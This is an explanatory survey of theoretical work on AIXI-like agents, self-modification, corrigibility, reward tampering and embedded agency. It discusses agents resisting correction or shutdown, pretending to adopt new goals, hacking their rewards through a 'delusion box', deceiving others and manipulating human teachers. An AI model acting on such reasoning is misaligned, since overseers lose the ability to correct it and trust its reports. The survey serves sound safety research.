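A hedonistic agent values a future by the scores its later utility functions will give. AIXI is not hedonistic, because it scores every simulated future with the same utility function, u. This holds even when u is a sum of rewards, because those rewards arrive in AIXI's percepts and are not scores given by later utility functions.

AIXI predicts its own behaviour as the ignorant agent does, because its formula has the policy being evaluated choose every action up to the horizon. Everitt and colleagues remark that agents designed on the assumption that actions never affect the agent itself are typically ignorant in this sense.

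In Hutter's model, this ignorance does no harm because the assumption is true. It becomes a risk when an AIXI-like program runs on a machine that it can damage or reprogram. Suppose the agent predicts the same percepts from two outputs, one of which would also overwrite its program. It rates them equally and might choose either. If the chess interface gave no reward for the rewriting command, the agent's only reason to avoid it would be the small loss of one cycle's reward. If the command brought a small bonus, the agent would use it.

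The programs competing in AIXItl and the agent with a two-cycle window make similar mistakes about how their later actions will be chosen.

### Hibbard's tie-breaking rule

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker result than Theorem 16. In his model, a policy chooses both an action and the policy that will take over in the next cycle. The policy p* always chooses the best pair, as judged by a fixed utility function and a constant discount factor. Hibbard proves in Proposition 4 that p* never replaces itself.

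The proof is by contradiction. If p* replaced itself, the new policy would have to do strictly better after at least one possible percept. But after that percept, p* would again choose the best combination available, so no other policy could do strictly better.

The word "strictly" matters because Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a definite improvement. He finds this reasonable because a change without benefit is wasted effort. Everitt and colleagues object that he has shown only that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. Under Hibbard's rule, the ignorant chess agent would find that keeping u₁ and changing it tie at 1.2, so it would keep u₁. Theorem 16 doesn't need such a rule.

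Relying on Hibbard's rule would be risky for a physical agent, because an action that looks attractive may also modify the agent in a harmful way. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. If an ignorant rover expects a route over the rock to be faster than the alternative, it sees no tie between them, so the rule does not apply and the rover takes the route that damages it.

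Hibbard also considers why Proposition 4 does not prevent an agent from improving its beliefs. An agent judges a new utility function by predicting the consequences of adopting it. It cannot judge a new prediction method this way, because it would have to predict those consequences with the old method. Instead, it improves its predictions by learning from its history, which the framework already includes.

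### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes an agent that can rewrite all of its software. The agent starts with two programs that run side by side. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the utility function.

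The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that running it now would lead to higher expected utility than leaving the software unchanged. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The new code may even replace the utility function, but only if the searcher has proved that the change is better according to the old one.

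If the machine leaves its software unchanged, it keeps searching for better rewrites, so the proof must show that running the new code now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. The proof must also account for every later rewrite the new code might make. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no separate procedures for checking its changes to itself or its changes to how it makes them.

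Like the realistic agent, the Gödel machine judges a rewrite by its present utility function and considers what the new code would actually do. But it requires a proof of the rewrite's value, while the realistic agent relies on an estimate. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that only has to prove that a rewrite will not make things worse. This version might make many pointless changes, but none that lowers its expected utility, provided that its axioms are true.

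AIXItl also relies on proofs, but it cannot change its proof search. It has to finish its enormous setup phase even when acting sooner would be better. A Gödel machine could use AIXItl as its initial problem solver and then replace it. In Schmidhuber's example, the environment gives the highest reward for repeatedly pressing a lever. A short proof could show that interrupting the setup to press the lever would bring more reward.

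Because the machine needs a proof before it rewrites itself, it will miss some improvements. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some proofs may take too long to find. Missing these improvements doesn't threaten the stability of the machine's values, because it leaves itself unchanged when it cannot prove a benefit. But if the axioms describe the hardware or the environment incorrectly, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

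A stable utility function does not guarantee that the machine will remain intelligent. Schmidhuber notes that some environments give the most reward for repeating one simple action as quickly as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### When others can read the utility function

Hibbard and Everitt et al. both assume that the world does not react to the rewrite. Hibbard assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and Everitt et al. assume that percepts depend only on world actions. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines agents that live among others who can observe their goals.

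They describe a game between an AI system and a person called Alice. The AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, it has no reason to pay, and Alice knows this, so she is mean. The AI could solve the problem by visibly changing its utility function so that breaking a promise would be very costly to it. Suppose that Alice's being nice is worth 10 to the AI by its original function, and that the promised reward costs 3:

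| What the AI does | What Alice does | Result by the original function |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its utility function | Is mean | 0 |
| Visibly changes it, and later pays | Is nice | 7 |
| Successfully pretends to have changed it | Is nice | 10 |

The AI needs the rewrite to get the 7. Intending to keep the promise is not enough, because when the time comes to pay, not paying scores higher under its original function. Alice bases her decision on what she can see of the AI's goals, so the rewrite itself changes how she behaves.

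Miller and colleagues conclude that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off as measured by its current utility function. They expect this to happen mainly when the AI cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in its world would probably not change its utility function.

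Their other examples cover bargaining, blackmail and hostility. In a negotiation over how to split 100 dollars, an agent that would find anything below 80 dollars unbearable is likely to get 80, but two such agents would both get nothing. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might give itself an intense dislike of green ones. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the total number.

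An agent that always tells the truth can do worse than one that can lie. Suppose a castle is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they don't know which it is. The defender loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. A defender that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong if it is, so its silence reveals weakness, and it loses 5 on average. A defender known to be able to lie loses only 2, because attackers learn nothing from what it says.

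These agents still choose actions using their present utility function, as Omohundro's argument requires, and their case extends his example of the deterrent. They are also realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, but Theorem 16 doesn't apply to them because the agent's percepts include Alice's behaviour, which depends on the utility function the agent has installed.

A series of such changes can still end very badly by the original function's standards. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives equal weight to both goals. The allies then unexpectedly meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip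 maximiser now wants to destroy paperclips, although it judged each change to be an improvement at the time.

The AI could have prevented this with a rule against any later change that its original utility function would reject. But others would then trust it less, because they would know that its old goals still influenced its decisions. Others also have to consider that the AI may only be pretending to have changed its utility function, or may have hidden a program that will later restore the original.

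Miller and colleagues' strongest claim is that if many AI systems with the same technology compete for scarce resources, and falling slightly behind means death, the systems may give up nearly all their original goals for those that best influence others. The argument relies on simple games and strong assumptions, including that the systems fail to agree on limits to the competition. The promise to Alice is enough to show that an agent can have a reason to change its utility function when others can read it. It is much less clear how often AI systems would have such a reason.

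Miller and colleagues think that some apparent changes of goals are not real. They discuss a machine that has an internal counter for its progress towards a goal and finds that it can raise the counter directly. In their view, the designers were wrong about the goal, because the machine was maximising the counter from the start. The hedonistic chess agent can be interpreted the same way. Its stored function changes from u₁ to "always 1", but both before and after the switch it maximises the scores that its later functions will give.

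### The cost of a stable utility function

A realistic agent protects its utility function even if the designers made a mistake in writing it. Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist if the designers try to correct the mistake. AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets its designers correct it, and a realistic agent is not corrigible by default.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines somebody trying to make a chess robot play checkers as well. The robot resists because it would play less chess. Suppose this change would halve the agent's score, as measured by u₁, from 0.6 to 0.3 per cycle. Its total would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, so the agent would give up as much as 0.6 to prevent the change. It would resist being switched off even more, since it would then play no chess.

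In Everitt and colleagues' model, only the agent can change its utility function, so Theorem 16 does not prove that the agent will resist correction by its designers. But if designers can change the function too, a realistic agent will treat a correction like any other event that lowers its expected score. The ignorant agent would be easier to correct, because it expects to go on playing chess in the same way afterwards and so would have no reason to resist. The same mistaken expectation also exposes it to accidents.

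Designers may be able to persuade a realistic agent to accept new goals by threatening something worse. Omohundro suggests that a system might accept them if the alternative were destruction, and that a very poor one might let a marketer pay it to promote products. The chess agent would accept the correction, worth 0.6, if it otherwise faced more than a 50% chance of being switched off for good. But it would do better still by pretending to accept, so the threat works only if the designers can check what it has installed.

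A realistic agent may also remove features that its designers added on purpose. Agents like AIXI can explore too little, and a common remedy is to make them occasionally take a random action. Random actions usually lower expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

Some researchers have since looked for utility functions that allow correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) discusses an agent's reasons both to preserve its goal and to change it. It calls a goal interruptible if, among other conditions, the possibility of an update through a designated channel never changes which actions are optimal. A chess agent with such a goal would choose the same moves whether or not its designers might interrupt it.

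*Corrigibility Transformation* also includes a test for whether a goal encourages an agent to tamper with that goal. The test caps the value of a future in which the goal changes at what it would be if the goal stayed the same. If the cap changes the set of optimal actions, the goal encourages tampering. In the game with Alice, the AI's goal fails the test because the cap reduces the value of the AI's rewrite from 7 to 0, which is no better than doing nothing. The paper also defines recursive corrigibility, which covers the separate agents that Omohundro thought an AI might build to get around restrictions. A goal is recursively corrigible only if any agents it encourages the AI to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

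*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) takes a more flexible approach, giving the system additional goals about how its main goals may change. These use the contraction mapping theorem. If a procedure brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeating it always leads to the same final point, wherever it starts. For example, if each rewrite changed the system's goals at most half as much as the one before, the total change could never exceed twice the first. A similar construction aims for moderate change instead of complete stability.

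*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the 2016 paper and later research on reward tampering to make a stronger claim, that an agent has a formally derived incentive to modify human enforcement that stands between it and its goal. The 2016 theorems alone do not support this, because their model includes no human enforcers, but the claim fits Everitt and colleagues' informal warning about resistance.

An agent can also become harder to correct without changing its utility function. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that a self-modifying agent may change which hypotheses it can represent, how it learns from evidence, or which further edits it will accept. These changes can improve its performance in the short term but weaken the effect of later feedback. Everitt and colleagues' theorems do not cover such changes, because their model lets the agent rewrite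 its policy or its utility function but not its beliefs. Suppose the chess agent could speed up its play by deleting the part of its program that learns from rare events. The agent might estimate that the deletion would score higher under u₁, and after making it, the agent would learn little from the occasional corrections its trainers send.

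## Tampered inputs and damaged hardware: AIXI as a machine in the world

An agent can defeat its designers' purpose without changing its utility function. For instance, the chess agent of Everitt and colleagues could arrange high rewards for lost games while keeping u₁ the same. This is reward tampering, which many writers call wireheading. A real machine can also be damaged, because heat, a falling rock or an engineer can alter the memory that holds its program and utility function. AIXI's formula doesn't explicitly cover either danger, so how AIXI handles them depends on what its hypotheses about the world can predict.

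### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) use an imaginary device, the delusion box, to study tampering. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. One part of each action is an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, and goes to the "inner environment". The other part is a program for the box. The inner environment sends out a percept, the box runs the agent's program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes on every percept unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider a box very likely.

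The box and the inner environment together form one ordinary environment for the agent. The example therefore keeps the agent separate from the world, as Hutter does, and AIXI can represent the box without difficulty.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that all plan as AIXI does. They differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future:

| Agent | What earns utility | Which future cycles count | Uses the box? |
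|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest percept | All cycles up to a fixed distance ahead, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Percepts that show a certain goal, at most once | All, with half the weight for each cycle of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next percept correctly | All cycles up to a fixed distance ahead, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Having ruled out as many hypotheses as possible, by weight | One cycle at a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

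The reward-seeking agent programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it would get without using one. Using the box brings an expected reward of at least P per cycle. Leaving it alone brings at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that averages 0.6 per cycle without the box will use it by the time it is 71% sure it exists, while one that averages 0.9 may leave it alone until it is 91% sure.

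The goal-seeking agent needs much less certainty, because its utility halves with each cycle of delay. Suppose that reaching the goal honestly would take 20 cycles, but a faked sequence of 5 percepts would also satisfy the utility function. Faking is then better whenever P is above 2^(5 − 20), or about 1 in 33,000.

The prediction-seeking agent can program the box to output only zeros, which are the easiest percepts to predict. It will discover this option before it understands the world. In learning to predict a complicated environment, the agent makes about as many errors as the environment's program has bits. It makes fewer in learning only that the environment contains a box, because many environment programs share this feature and their combined weight is larger than the weight of the true one.

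The knowledge-seeking agent prefers real percepts to faked ones because real percepts can help it decide between the many hypotheses that contain a box. A faked percept comes from the agent's own program, so it gives the agent no information about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau give this argument for an agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. They call most of their results "statements" and "arguments" because they could not prove all of them rigorously.

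"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent behaves as its designers specified, but they specified only that it seek information. Its utility function gives it no reason to be useful to people or to avoid harming them when it experiments.

Ring and Orseau remark that a Gödel machine would use the box too. Its proofs protect it from rewrites that lower expected utility, but the box raises it. The same applies to every agent with a stable utility function of the first three kinds. The function still ranks histories as it did at the start, and the agent has found one that ranks near the top.

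### Would AIXI hack its own reward?

Hutter had already discussed the problem in his 2007 survey. He expected sufficiently intelligent agents to increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He considered this a general problem of intelligence superior to ours, not one specific to AIXI. Where there are no people to manipulate, for example because the rewards serve the agent's survival, AIXI might hack the reward signal itself. But he thought it would probably resist, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to people who avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

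The prediction holds only if tampering is dangerous enough. Suppose AIXI has 1,000 cycles left and earns 0.6 in each without tampering, a total of 600. If tampering raises the reward to 1 per cycle, AIXI gains by tampering as long as it survives for more than 600 further cycles. AIXI values survival as a means of collecting rewards, so it would give up almost 400 cycles of life for the higher rate, whereas the delusion box doesn't shorten its life at all.

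The comparison with drugs is also weak because a drug user may lose the ability to look after himself, whereas Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can replace the reward in each percept and leave the observation unchanged. It still observes the world accurately and can reason about threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the whole percept, so they can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau find these two more like human addicts.

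Hutter later took a less hopeful view. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), he, Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi wrote that nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, given its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", citing Ring and Orseau. The delusion-box argument supports this for an agent that believes it has an opportunity to tamper, but it doesn't establish that every AIXI will form that belief. Under the dogmatic priors that Leike and Hutter constructed, AIXI may keep to one policy for ever and never discover what else it could do. The agent's actions must also be able to affect the reward channel. A robot with arms in the same room as its reward circuit has far more opportunity to tamper than a chess program whose only outputs are legal moves.

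Designers could instead try to remove the incentive. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard starts from Hutter's remark about corrupting the source of rewards. He adapts AIXI's equations so that the agent learns to model its own calculations of future value, and proposes a way to avoid the corruption within that framework.

### Scoring hidden states instead of percepts

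The three agents that rely on the box all have utility functions that depend only on percepts. The alternative mentioned earlier, a function that scores what happens inside each environment program, could also count events the agent never observes.

A cleaning robot can press a button, after which its camera shows a tidy room. Two programs fit its history. In q₁, with weight 1/4, the button feeds a stored picture to the camera. In q₂, with weight 1/8, it starts a cleaning machine. A utility function that counts pictures of tidy rooms gives 1 under both programs, so the expected utility of pressing the button is 1. A function that examines the simulated room gives 0 under q₁ and 1 under q₂, so the expected utility is 1/8 divided by 3/8, or 1/3. With this second function, the robot would tidy the room by hand instead if it could do so with a success rate of 80%.

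The same reasoning applies to any delusion box. Suppose the designers give a score of 0 to every history that involves using the box, in every program where the box deceives. The agent will then take the action that operates the box only if, under other likely programs, that action is harmless and brings a real benefit. This solves the problem in theory, but the designers would have to recognise a deceptive box inside an arbitrary program, just as they would have to recognise a tidy room.

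Any behaviour that comes from scoring hidden states can also come from scoring only percepts and actions. In the example, a function that gives 1/3 to the history "pressed the button, saw a tidy room" makes the robot choose exactly as before. In general, one can score a complete history with the weighted average of the scores of all the programs that fit it. But scoring hidden states lets designers write down what they want more directly. The converted function is also harder to compute, because the average requires dividing by the total weight of the programs, which is uncomputable.

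The method needs hypotheses with simulated internal states that can be examined. Some definitions of AIXI replace environment programs with probability distributions over percepts, and a distribution alone has no such states.

A more serious problem arises if the true environment is not among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI may still predict its percepts well with programs that approximate the world. But these programs are selected for predicting percepts accurately, and nothing ensures that their hidden states are accurate too. A program could predict every camera image correctly and still be wrong about the cupboard outside the camera's view. If the utility function scores the cupboard, the robot would then choose its actions based on a false model of it. Any machine built to approximate AIXI could have this problem, because its environment includes the machine itself.

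### Why none of AIXI's hypotheses contains AIXI

In Hutter's model, AIXI and its environment have separate work tapes, so AIXI acts on its world from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. But for an artificial agent in the real world, the laws of physics that govern its surroundings also govern its own calculations. Researchers call such an agent embedded.

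AIXI's hypotheses are programs that a computer can run, or at most probabilities that a computer can approximate from below. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute. A hypothesis that contained an exact copy of AIXI would have to compute AIXI's action for any history, which no program can do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of one AIXI that has another in its environment. The true environment is then outside the class of environments that the first AIXI considers. The guarantee that AIXI will learn to predict its percepts assumes that the true environment is in that class, so the guarantee no longer applies.

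A physical machine can run only a computable approximation of AIXI, such as AIXItl. AIXItl needs about 2^l times as long as it allows each of its candidate programs, so none of them can simulate it. But Hutter's standard for a valid claim sets no time limit on environment programs, so it includes worlds that contain AIXItl. A candidate might therefore rely on a proof about such a world instead of a simulation, if a short enough proof exists.

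The difficulty extends beyond Hutter's agents. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares describes it as a general problem of induction, in which an agent must use its sensory data to infer the larger universe that computes the agent.

The missing hypothesis may matter less for predicting percepts than it seems. An environment program receives the agent's actions as input, so it doesn't need to calculate them. It can use ordinary physics to describe the robot's arms, cables and camera, and even the warmth of its processor, as long as the choice of action comes from outside the program. The remaining gap is in AIXI's formula, which assumes that the policy under evaluation will choose every action up to the horizon.

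### How far AIXI can foresee its own destruction

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) state that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot, even in principle, predict that something outside them will change their source code, although a Gödel machine could accept new code from outsiders who supplied a proof of its value. They warn that an agent that doesn't recognise that its code could be changed from outside may tend toward highly risky behaviour.

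AIXI has a partial substitute for such a prediction. An environment program can use the agent's actions until a certain event and ignore them afterwards. Such a program can in effect predict that, after a particular action, the agent's outputs will change nothing. In a long argument about this under the post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* on the forum LessWrong, one participant maintained that Solomonoff induction could learn enough about the machine for AIXI to preserve it.

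Suppose a robot can drop a rock on itself and get a reward of 1 for doing so. Otherwise it gets 0.6 in this cycle and each of the next 99. One hypothesis predicts that the rock will crush the robot and every later reward will be 0, while another predicts that everything will carry on as usual.

| Action | Total if the rock crushes the robot | Total if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the rock | 1 | 60.4 |
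| Leave it alone | 60 | 60 |

A calculation shows that AIXI leaves the rock alone if it gives the first hypothesis a probability above 0.7%. A modest suspicion that the rewards will stop is enough, because AIXI could lose so much reward. It doesn't need to know that the machine under the rock is "itself".

But the agent needs some basis for this suspicion, since both hypotheses fit everything that happened before the rock fell. It may have watched rocks crush other machines, and a program that applies the same physics to all cables is shorter than one that makes the agent's own cables indestructible. Without such evidence, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis depends on the universal prior, and it can't learn by trial and error because it would not survive the first error.

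Hutter expects a robot that gets less reward when it malfunctions to learn to maintain itself. A flat battery is different, because the robot works perfectly until the battery is nearly empty and then suddenly stops, so the evidence that batteries matter comes too late for it to recharge. He concludes that a robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive, which animals get from reflexes, innate behaviour and a protected childhood.

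The missing probability described earlier may also give AIXI a built-in estimate of its chance of dying, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue. This estimate is only as accurate as the programs behind it, so AIXI still needs evidence about rocks and batteries.

Damage to the processor is harder for AIXI to foresee than damage to its cables. The participant who had defended AIXI in the LessWrong discussion eventually identified why. In a faithful simulation of the robot, events in the world affect the camera and, through it, the processor's input wire. They don't affect the output wire through the processor, because AIXI's formula sets the voltage there. If a laser cut the processor in half, the simulation would still place AIXI's chosen action on the output wire.

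An opponent in the same discussion gave the example of a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. AIXItl might notice that the memory's contents correspond to its own calculations, but it would not give up any reward to protect them, because it would expect to calculate correctly whatever happened to the memory. If flipped bits regularly led to lower rewards, the agent could learn to avoid them, as it would anything else followed by low rewards. The opponent replied that this wouldn't work in every situation, and the defender did not claim that an embodied AIXI would be optimal.

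A program that ignores the agent's actions can represent even this kind of damage. It could model the robot's arms as moved by some other routine after the cosmic ray. It wouldn't describe a change in AIXI's utility function, but it would predict the same lost reward. AIXI again has trouble getting evidence for such a program, because it treats its past actions as given and updates its hypotheses only on the percepts that followed them. An action in the history that AIXI would never have chosen might lead a person to suspect a fault in the machine, but it doesn't lead AIXI to that conclusion, because no hypothesis loses weight for failing to predict an action.

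Sometimes a machine also needs to change its program deliberately. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* includes a game in which an agent must commit itself in its own code to complete a trade, much as in the game with Alice. AIXItl cannot make this commitment if the machine's outputs go only to its motors. If they go to its program memory, it can, but it may replace itself with something useless in the first cycle, and the guarantees about AIXItl don't cover the successor.

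One reader suggested a compromise in which the machine saves a backup of AIXItl, runs the program AIXItl has written, and restores the backup when that program finishes. If the programming language allows only programs that are certain to finish, and gives them no access to the backup, AIXItl can rewrite the robot as often as it likes. But AIXItl still doesn't understand that it might die, and anything in the world that destroys the backup destroys the agent.

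### When somebody else overwrites the utility function

Heinisch lists three ways the memory holding a utility function might change. An accident could overwrite it, programmers could correct a mistake in it, or the agent could alter it to get a higher score. The first two need no decision by the agent, so its reasons for protecting the function matter only if it foresees the change.

A game from the discussion of her post makes this concrete. An agent sends a signal, A or B, and then a second signal. Between the two, an outside program overwrites its utility function in a predictable way:

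| Signals sent | Original utility | Utility after overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that expects to keep its original function plans to send A twice for a utility of 10. After the first A, its new function makes it send B, and the outcome is worth −1 by the original function. An agent that foresees the overwriting knows that its second signal will be B whatever it sends first, so it starts with B and gets a utility of 1.

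Heinisch expected an AIXI-like agent to make the mistake because it would not foresee its own later choices. The ignorant agent makes the same error, but here an outsider makes the change. Heinisch thought that an approximation of AIXI might, after many observations, include a simplified model of itself among its likely hypotheses, though she was unsure.

The hypothesis about ineffective outputs would also be enough, provided that the percepts include a record of the signals the machine really sent and the utility function depends on that record. A program that predicts that the second signal will be B, whatever AIXI chooses, gives AIXI the same forecast as the better-informed agent, and AIXI would start with B. But if nobody has overwritten anything before, AIXI has little reason to prefer this program to a simpler one in which its signals go through.

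Ring and Orseau examine agents that do anticipate such changes. In the second half of their paper, the agent's code is stored in the inner environment, which can read and modify it, and an infinitely fast external device runs whatever code is there. In each cycle, the agent proposes its next code, and the environment returns the code that will actually run. Unlike AIXI, the agent evaluates possible futures using the actions that the returned code would choose.

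A "survival agent" has a utility of 1 in every cycle in which its code is the original code, and 0 otherwise. Such an agent can be too cautious. Suppose that whenever it takes action 0, the environment deletes its code for one cycle and then restores it. Once the agent considers this pattern likely enough, it will never take action 0 again. If the environment later changes so that action 0 is harmless or useful, the agent won't find out.

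Ring and Orseau's main result here concerns the reward-seeking agent. They assume that the environment can replace the agent's code only with that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the delusion box output a reward of 0. The original agent sets the box to give a reward of 1 in every cycle. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original code is running, so the reward-seeking agent has the same utility as the survival agent and behaves the same way. The argument applies to an agent that knows its environment, but they expect a learning agent to approach this behaviour.

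In 2007, Hutter thought concern for survival would probably keep AIXI from hacking its reward. In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent hacks its reward first, and then has only its survival left to work for. Such an agent would guard its code against accidents and against programmers who want to correct it.

The other agents face harder choices. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might instead pursue the real goal if that is safe. The prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to avoid danger, but doing so causes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it needs its intelligence to learn, but it has to keep investigating as well, somewhat more timidly than before.

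An agent's record of the past is as vulnerable as its code. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) place the agent's memory in the environment, which can modify it, and show that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. Suppose, for example, that an agent has to go left in one cycle and right in the next, but the environment erases its memory in between. A fixed rule produces the same action both times and always fails, whereas tossing a coin in each cycle succeeds a quarter of the time. AIXI does not need to randomise, because its definition gives it a complete and accurate history. On a real machine, an intact utility function could be applied to a false history.

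### Models that place the agent inside its world

One way to make AIXI account for its own machinery is to have it predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 paper on embeddedness analyses the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the same hypotheses have to explain both.

This changes how the agent evaluates its options. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. One predicts that the machine will pull lever L with probability 0.9 and that L gives a reward of 1. The other predicts that it will pull L with probability 0.1 and that L gives no reward. AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from pulling L. Joint AIXI expects 0.9, because it counts the pull itself as evidence for the first hypothesis, whose probability rises to 0.9. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. It lets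 an action count against a hypothesis that predicted the action was unlikely, but it also lets the agent find an option more attractive merely because choosing it would be evidence of a higher reward.

Joint AIXI may also fail to learn very simple facts. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the environment returns each action as the reward, so action 1 brings a reward of 1 and action 0 brings 0. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to the correct rewards shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer, while the probability under AIXI's own distribution stays above a fixed positive number. If the probabilities of the next symbol are rescaled to add up to one, the joint distribution learns every deterministic environment, but it is not known whether this is also true of environments that involve chance.

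These failures may never occur in practice. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions, and the harmful sequences of actions are uncomputable. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself, or whether it behaves well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2015. It extends the hypotheses with a reflective oracle, a device that supplies answers no ordinary program could calculate. The agent and its possible environments are then equally hard to compute, so the true world can be among the hypotheses even if it contains the agent. One such oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary computer can approximate the agent better and better. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach underappreciated, but it still assumes unlimited computing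 power. They also say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Self-AIXI, a related agent from 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment and plans only one step ahead.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, by Orseau and Ring, goes furthest in treating the agent as part of the world. In their first model, the environment can change all of the agent's code and memory, but a separate machine still runs the code. No agent can do at least as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment, because for any given agent, some environment detects its code, gives it a reward of 0 for ever and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

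In their second model, the environment also runs the code. A designer chooses an initial program π₁ of at most l bits, and from then on the laws of the environment determine everything. If πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time t, the value of a history of such contents is

```
V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_πₜ  ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]
```

Here ρ gives the probability of each next state of that part of the world, and γₜ is the weight of cycle t. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one contains no max, because it treats the agent's later choices like any other events in the world. The only thing left to choose is π₁, which the designer picks. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

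Orseau and Ring give an example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside the agent, called its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that avoids them for longest. The utility function defines which program is best, but it need not appear anywhere in that program. An engineer who searched the agent's cells might find routines for dodging gliders but no stored utility function to overwrite.

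## Whether the argument carries over to agents that learn their utility function

The case for AIXI's fixed utility function assumes that somebody writes the function down before the first cycle. Many goals are too complicated to write down, so an agent may have to learn what to value from examples, instructions or people's reactions. Its values might then change as it learns, depending on how it plans while it is still unsure what its utility function should be.

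### Agents built around an unchanging goal

People who write about AI safety often cite AIXI as the model of a "wrapper-mind", an agent with a single final goal that nothing inside the agent can change. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022) introduced the term on LessWrong in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*. An earlier post by the same writer, *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, describes the structure. An outermost loop pursues the final goal by choosing which of the agent's abilities to use and when. The abilities have narrower aims. For example, the agent plays chess well because it has a routine that tries to win, while the outer loop only decides when a game would be useful.

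AIXItl fits this description more literally than AIXI does. Its competing programs supply the abilities, AIXItl chooses which one acts by comparing their proven claims, and no program can change the measure. AIXI has a single formula that ranks all policies, with no separate abilities to wrap.

nostalgebraist doubts that advanced AI must have this structure. Humans are the only known beings with human-level intelligence, and their goals change over time, often with their approval. Most machine-learning models don't seem to be wrapper-minds either. The exceptions are programs such as the Go player AlphaGo, which runs inside a search procedure aimed at winning, and even AlphaGo plays well without the search. An agent that already has a fixed goal will protect it, but this doesn't explain how an agent would come to have one.

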